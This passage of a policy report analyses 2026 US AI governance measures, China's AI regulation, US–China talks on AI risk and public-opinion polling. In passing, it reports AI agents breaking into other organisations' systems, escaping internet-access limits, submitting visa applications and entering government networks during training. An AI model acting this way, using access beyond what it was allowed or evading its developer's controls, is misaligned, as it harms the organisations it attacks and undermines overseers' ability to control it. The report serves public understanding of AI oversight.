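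The warnings became blunter in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press.

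By 14 September Trump had rejected new guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The law enforcement argument doesn't fit the summer's events very well. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses AI to attack a computer, but in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI failed to control its own agents.

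Sacks, by contrast, told the heads of AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). KUNR presents this as support for a slowdown, but it is also an argument against government involvement. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

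OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down for short periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week suspension of some training in August and a delay of the company's largest planned training run until the 28th. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies chose to make these pauses themselves, and each pause probably delayed their work more than any federal measure imposed in 2026.

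### The White House accord

On 29 September, a little over two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

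The accord is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It commits each company to four layers of controls. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for each layer, which the White House published and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Layer | What the company promised | Date set in December |
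| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
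| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

By early December the accord had produced a schedule, and the first deadline was still weeks away. A company can meet every date without finishing an audit. The published terms do not name a level of danger at which a company would have to stop, require it to publish its auditor's findings, or set a penalty for failure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, who may be reluctant to displease a client.

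The outside audit resembles the first step in Amodei's essay but is weaker, because an auditor might learn of a dangerous experiment only afterwards, while an evaluator working inside the company could see it before it began. The accord omits his other two proposals, although the companies did agree to meet regularly and set common safety standards. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", Basu reports, whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump.

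The companies agreed that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That could help supporters of the FRONTIER Act, because six companies have now accepted outside audits in principle. They would find it harder to argue later that audits would make the US lose the race with China.

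Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day. Under the order, agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Business Standard adds that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. CAISI, the government's testing centre, became CAISSI. On 18 November, the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, as Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports.

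The new name does not by itself change what the centre tests, but it could confuse the debate. Campaigners want a ban on developing superintelligence, which would mean a ban on all AI as the government now uses the word.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He helped set up a cybersecurity practice at his old law firm, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but has never worked in the technology industry. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research.

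Trump gave the Force the aims of keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. Clayton had already dismissed calls for a pause, pointing out that other countries were still developing AI. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because the leading country can more easily deal with dangers, "particularly from our adversaries".

His argument is reasonable for dangers that come from abroad. It is much weaker for the break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic were among the world's leading developers when their agents attacked other organisations. Their lead did not prevent those attacks, and may have made them more likely if the companies were hurrying to keep it.

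The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out the government's role. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes what it did at the start:

- It warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".
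- It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".
- It put Michael in charge of building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of break-ins and other failures.
- It took up its first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so the warning about late notification carries no new penalty. A company may still worry about its federal contracts or about the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating AI developers. California requires companies to report incidents and fines those that don't, and New York soon will too, so the federal system will add the most if it is faster or covers smaller incidents.

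Both projects also depend on people with a stake in earlier disputes. Sacks co-chairs the council of science advisers that the Force asked to assess the risks, and he had reportedly objected to the May order. Michael works for the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over limits on the use of its models. A company in that position might hesitate to tell the Pentagon about a model's strange behaviour. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had a similar worry about the June order, that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

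The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and others who misuse AI. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The published aims barely cover accidents caused by American developers' models.

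### What moved the White House

The threat to computer systems best explains the June order. The order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, came within two months of the Mythos announcement, and gives leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. It refers to "new national security considerations" from advanced AI but mentions neither Mythos nor a loss of control over AI. Researchers had warned about extinction for three years without persuading Trump to adopt a comparable measure.

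Mythos gave officials a stronger case for acting than those warnings did. The danger was specific, the possible victims included banks and hospitals in every state, and agencies already existed to deal with it. The remedy, finding and repairing flaws, also did not require developers to build less powerful models. People who fear that a future system will escape human control cannot offer officials such a simple task.

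Some of the policy predated April. CAISI had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements since 2024, and Trump called for more such testing in his 2025 AI Action Plan. The order extended this work and gave the NSA a central role. Mythos therefore seems to have made an existing policy more urgent.

Company support explains the form of the order better than its timing. Fortune reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, and its voluntary terms made that easy. But some in the industry had fought over the length of the access period, and BGR says companies complained about many of the parts that stayed in. They evidently preferred this order to a compulsory one, but that doesn't mean they asked for it. Trump also gained little partisan advantage from the order, since the midterm election was still five months away and Mark Warner, a senior Democratic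 senator, welcomed the policy too.

The causes of the autumn measures are harder to separate. The break-ins clearly affected their content. The accord commits companies to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the Force began by demanding prompt reports of such failures. Amodei's essay may have influenced the promise of outside audits, but Trump rejected guardrails two days after it appeared. He then accepted a document without binding guardrails, so he did not have to change his position.

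The companies' support was essential this time because the accord consists of their own promises. They had just suffered embarrassing failures, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to give outsiders access. Self-regulation also gave the companies a way to answer demands for a law.

The election probably affected the timing of the accord, which Trump signed five weeks before the vote, when lawmakers were under growing pressure to slow AI down. CBS News found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably fail to ensure that people used AI appropriately. But the administration kept working on the accord after the election and set the audit dates a month later. This is some evidence that it wanted more than votes, although the Republicans' defeat gave the White House a new reason to make self-regulation look serious before Democrats took over Congress.

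The reporting duty Biden imposed ended after a change of president, and none of these measures has yet been through one. The next president could cancel the June order with a signature and ignore the accord. Measures that agencies or companies find useful for other reasons, such as the clearinghouse for software flaws, are the most likely to survive.

### How rivalry cut the measures back and also supported them

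Fear of losing the lead to China delayed the June order and probably cut the government's time with each model from 90 days to 30. It also helps explain the explicit bar on licensing, since the order credits America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also treats the bar as a sign that the administration is concerned about competitiveness. In the autumn, Trump rejected binding guardrails altogether, partly on the grounds of competition with China.

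Rivalry with China also gave officials a reason to look more closely at American developers. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American technology from theft by adversaries among the order's main purposes. To stop China from obtaining a dangerous model, the government has to know that the model exists, what it can do, who has access and whether anyone has broken in. A safety regulator would ask for much of the same information, but Republicans who would oppose a regulator can support the NSA asking for it.

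In June, Washington reportedly restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which would be a binding control. The evidence comes from machine-written press summaries on an OECD website, and they disagree about the reason. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) links the restrictions to CIA director John Ratcliffe's comparison of advanced AI to nuclear weapons. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026) links them to an unverified claim that the models broke into classified NSA systems during an exercise. If the restrictions were real, the administration was willing to impose binding limits on a frontier developer when it could describe the danger as a foreign threat.

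But this kind of oversight concentrates on stopping outsiders from stealing or misusing a model, so it can miss a model that behaves dangerously while its own developer is running it. A company could have excellent protection against Chinese spies and still lose control of an agent during a test. The accord's internal controls and Michael's reporting system would cover both dangers, but as of early December the companies had until the end of the month to announce how the controls would work.

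## China's AI policy and the US–China talks on AI risk

Trump delayed the June order and rejected binding guardrails partly because he feared losing the lead to China. That fear is most justified if China is trying to build the most powerful AI first. Some Chinese companies say they are, but the government's plans are mostly about using AI and making chips at home.

### What Beijing is trying to do

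China's main AI programme is called AI Plus. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. Its targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030 in fields including industry, science, consumer services and government. The plan has no target date for AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

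In October 2025, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but it did not list AI models.

State spending follows the same priorities. China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), almost six times as much as the national AI fund created in January 2025. Alibaba, one of the biggest private spenders, promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing, or about $18 billion a year. Five American companies committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, according to The Next Web.

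### The evidence on whether China is racing

Several pieces of evidence support the view that China is racing to build advanced AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said superintelligence was the ultimate goal. China's armed forces have written about "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, possibly to protect secrets.

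In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials, also told the country to take general AI seriously. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so the Politburo may have meant only the latter. Wu and Liang were clearer that they meant AGI, but as company heads they also have reason to impress investors and recruits.

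Beijing's chip policy is the best evidence against a race. Beijing held back purchases of H20 and H200 chips, accepting weaker AI in the short term to build up its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within a few years would want every good chip it could get. Beijing also lets Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, which gives American developers free access to them.

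A patient competitor might make the same choices, and a published plan would not include a secret programme. But a secret attempt to overtake the United States would be hard to supply with enough computing power. Matching Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, would take the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is two-fifths of the total computing power that ChinaTalk's analyst estimated China has, including chips rented abroad.

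Some American advocates of a tough line have noticed the difference. One is Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the proposal to use the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance. In August 2025, he and the technology researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley was fixated on superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to work.

On the available evidence, China's government seems to be competing hard over chips and adoption, while private laboratories try to reach the frontier, more than the country is rushing as a whole to build superintelligence. This weakens the strong version of the race argument, in which the country that comes second is soon at the winner's mercy. It barely weakens the modest version, because Chinese developers would still carry on if American ones stopped. Beijing could also change its priorities, especially if it saw that an American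 company was close to a decisive advantage.

### What China regulates

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States does at the federal level. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

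A technical document that a standards committee issued in 2024 gives an idea of what the assessment involves:

1. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The risks begin with content that violates "core socialist values" and include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers.
2. It draws a sample of questions and checks that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable.
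3. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and tests a random sample of at least 300. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample.
4. It also prepares at least 500 harmless questions and tests a random sample of at least 300, to make sure that the model does not refuse more than 5 per cent.

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a mark people can notice and another in the file's metadata. The newest rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that these services show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over if a user talked about suicide.

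These rules mainly serve political control, social stability and user protection, but officials also adjust them to the economy. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in July 2025 that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about China's technology and economy, and loosens it when it worries about them. For example, the State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans listed a comprehensive AI law, but its 2025 plan did not.

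The rules do much less about catastrophic risk. Companies do not have to register a model that they develop or use without offering it to the public in China. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during training and tests inside American companies, and a Chinese laboratory could have a similar accident without breaking the registration rule. The published tests also measure what a model says to users, which reveals little about whether it can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

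In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, lists among its risks AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The September 2025 version gives more space to the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction. But the framework is voluntary, as are the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024.

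Practice seems to lag behind these promises. In its July 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu, the only Chinese developers it assessed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may miss safety work that Chinese developers have not made public.

China's record doesn't clearly support either side of the American debate over AI regulation. Chinese developers stayed within about seven months of the frontier while they had to register services before release, a requirement that American opponents of regulation say would do the United States too much harm. However, the registration process checks political content, which is different from testing for dangerous abilities, and nobody knows how much closer to the frontier the developers would be without it.

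### Two agreements under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the meeting candid and constructive and said American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

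The two presidents went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, according to both governments, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest US–China statement on AI risk so far, because both sides published the same commitment. It required no change from Washington, which had already adopted the policy in 2022. Neither country can check whether the other keeps the commitment, because nuclear command systems are among the most secret that any state has and satellites cannot detect changes to software.

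### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. On the flight home he said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and when reporters asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails, but that is hard to accept because Trump said only that they had discussed "possibly" working together.

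Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue with the US on AI governance. Both governments worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out the Chinese and US leaders' "important consensus" on AI, as Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) reports.

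The September summit in Washington produced the most specific result. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same three points. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

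Xi and Trump described the purpose of the talks differently. Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that superintelligence would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. That claim is doubtful because China imposes binding rules on its own AI developers.

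The channel has no published rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that officials had discussed warnings about uncontrolled AI agents and about cyberattacks by groups outside government. But Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House document does not name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that would require its use. By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed in principle to explore.

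### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations before that month's meeting by saying the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

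Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, and American officials afterwards made two claims that the Chinese account does not support. On 20 November Trump said super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set "joint guardrails". NPR calls this a new move for Trump, but neither he nor his officials explained what the guardrails would cover or when the countries would negotiate them. He was also under pressure over technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

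The official Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump proposed cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". It mentions an agreement to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no guardrails. Beijing has therefore not publicly committed itself to guardrails, though this doesn't prove that Trump invented the agreement on them, because Chinese readouts often leave things out.

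Bessent made the other claim, about military AI, in two versions. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that an AI makes. The second was that no "major military operation" should start without a human, The Straits Times reports. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, that would meet the second standard but not the first. The second would hardly constrain either country, since neither has said it wants machines to start wars.

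In February 2026, 35 countries signed a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, but the United States and China did not, Reuters reported. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia later issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that covered UN reform, energy, international courts and nuclear security, but not AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026).

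At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. His position does not strictly rule out a deal between the two governments, but it makes an international inspection agency unlikely. It also differs from that of Xi, who had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards.

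| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one account only | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views on AI risks | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: protest against US restrictions | That officials met |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | The matching statements, but not compliance |
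| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | US: possible "guardrails" | Whether the dialogue meets |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | US: the name "super intelligence" | Whether the governments publish rules for the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interest in cooperating on AI | US: "joint guardrails"; human involvement in military action | Nothing specific yet |

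### Why rivals might still agree

Rivals can agree on a measure that benefits both of them, whichever is ahead. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to use AI to make a pathogen, and neither would lose its position in the race by stopping one. A warning about an accident can also protect the country that sends it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during training, according to EconoTimes. If a model entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, the ministry would see an attack from American computers. A quick call from the US government to explain the accident could prevent retaliation.

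The Cold War offers a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. That agreement specified which incidents required notification, but Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning. EconoTimes reports that they also have no common understanding of how to respond.

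Even a well-defined channel works only if governments know what has happened and want to talk. An AI company would first have to notice the incident and tell its own government. That government might then stay silent, because a warning would reveal what the model can do and how badly its developer controlled it. The other government might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

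Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two countries start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, such as general methods for testing models. The gain would be modest, but officials could get to know each other before a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has this kind of arrangement in mind when he says that summits become valuable if they reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute.

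### What verification would need

A limit on dangerous AI development would be much harder to agree on than a warning channel, because a country that obeyed the limit while its rival cheated could lose its lead. Each side would need a way to detect cheating in time to respond.

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
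2. The developer keeps a log of its training runs and gives inspectors evidence that the log is accurate. Inspectors can repeat small parts of a run to check that they produce the recorded weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and look for fingerprints that don't match a declared run.
4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can hide a large number from inspection.

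The sampling is surprisingly easy. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent, for a forbidden run. The chance that an inspector misses all of them in a random sample of n chips is:

P(miss) = 0.98ⁿ

An inspector who checks 149 out of a million chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20,000 hidden chips. If those chips were H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, in about five months.

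Finding all the chips is the hard part. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of the number of smuggled chips in China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, over 50 times the 20,000 chips in the example. Chinese companies have a strong reason to hide smuggled chips from American inspectors, so the export controls have made a future agreement harder to verify. An amnesty for undeclared chips might help, but it would reward the smuggling that Congress is trying to stop.

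Satellites and records of electricity use could reveal very large data centres, though not what runs inside them. Inspectors would need access to commercial secrets, and existing chips would need new software or hardware to keep reliable records. Neither government has publicly proposed anything close to this. They have been able to discuss other measures partly because those measures need little verification.

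### Whether the talks are cover or delay

Sceptics in each country think the other side is using the talks to gain an advantage. American sceptics say that China gains from anything that slows the leader because it is behind, and that it may use the talks to seek relief from chip controls. China's protest in Geneva supports the second point. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, judged that the May summit had left strategic competition unchanged and that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

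Chinese sceptics can point to remarks Bessent made in May. He said that the United States would probably not be discussing AI with China if China were ahead, and that Washington would put American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing could see this as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

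The evidence for delay is mixed. Trump's efforts to win over Xi helped delay the remote access rule for months, so diplomacy did set back enforcement. But BIS issued the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing attended anyway. Neither government has slowed its AI developers because of the talks, so neither has yet lost ground in the race by taking part.

The talks may be more useful as political cover at home. Trump used China's supposed agreement as a reason to leave AI "exactly where it is", and a promise of joint guardrails lets him answer public fears without imposing any duty on American companies. Xi can present China as the responsible power while the CAC's binding tests mostly cover content. A working incident channel would still be valuable, even if both leaders used the talks this way.

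Trump and Xi have another chance to make progress on AI risk at the G20 summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If both governments then published the same list of incidents that require a warning, and named the offices that would send and receive it, they would have gone further than in any of the five earlier meetings.

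## What surveys and experiments show about warnings and the race argument

A single episode rarely shows why a government acted, because a warning, an election and a scandal can all come within weeks of each other. Researchers can isolate the effect of a warning by giving it to one group, withholding it from another and comparing their answers, though most participants in these studies do not make policy.

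### Safety against speed

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Republicans chose the rules almost as often as Democrats (79 per cent compared with 88 per cent). The polling company Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in technology, so the think tank had no obvious reason to want this result.

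The question combines AI safety with data security, so a person worried about stolen bank details might give the same answer as one worried about extinction. It also doesn't mention China, though other polls do, including a June 2024 poll reported by TIME and an April 2026 poll in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2024 poll, asked about several kinds of rules in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

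| Poll | Date and sample | For safety | For speed or no rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIME | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | Safety restrictions: 50% | Outpacing China: 23% |
| Vigers and Lall | Spring 2025, US adults | Keeping rules, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Fastest development, with fewer rules: 9% |
| Change Research | April 2026, US voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead: a majority | A minority |
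| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% |

The 2024 poll, which mentions China, has the lowest figure for safety in the table. This may mean naming a rival weakens support for rules, but the polls also differ in year, sample and wording.

Wording alone can change poll results a great deal. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66 to 21. Republicans were more likely to support "safety testing" before release (72 per cent) than "national-security testing" (65 per cent), so describing a measure as national security doesn't always increase their support. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in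 online panels, which may not represent voters well even after weighting.

Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 43 per cent thought US leadership extremely or very important, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats saying so. Pew's lower figure may not mean that support fell. Only 22 per cent told Pew that US leadership was not too or not at all important, so as many as 78 per cent may have considered it important to some degree.

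RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race. People who knew more about AI cared more about U.S. leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, age and education. The public therefore seems to accept the race argument's goal of leading in AI but not, in most polls, its claim that safety rules must give way to that goal.

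### The midterm exit polls

In NBC's exit poll of November 2026, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56 per cent, but for "AI and data centers". The difference in wording matters because a voter could fear losing control of AI without caring about a nearby data centre.

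An August survey of 1,000 adults gives a better idea of what voters had in mind. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. When people explained their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and not all of those would have been thinking of a catastrophe.

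General views of AI still played some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. It also found that data centres were not voters' most important issue. The exit polls give the new Congress a reason to act on AI, but a law on electricity prices might satisfy many of these voters better than one on frontier models.

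### What officials say

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before the first wave of public warnings, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

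With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, so the 18-point rise is almost certainly real. But ChatGPT and the pause letter both came out between the two surveys, and the extinction statement appeared during the second, so the surveys cannot separate their effects. The officials also expected harms much less dramatic than extinction, such as more surveillance (83 per cent) and misinformation (69 per cent), and most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI soon.

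State legislators have more power over AI companies. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 of them to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 (fewer than 2 per cent) did. Of these, 73 per cent chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks easy enough to address. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal government regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans. The legislators who replied were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

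The same paper examines how legislators treated actual bills. In 2019, supporters of an Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial first argued that it would prevent racial bias. When that met resistance, they argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The bill passed unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote. The reason given for a rule can evidently affect whether it divides the parties, though Idaho's supporters also weakened their bill.

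Hatz and colleagues note that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. The increase shows growing attention to AI, but not whether the sponsors feared a catastrophe, China or fake videos. Counting how often bills and hearings mention each concern would be better evidence of their motives, although politicians can mention China to win votes for a bill they want for another reason.

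### An experiment on sitting legislators

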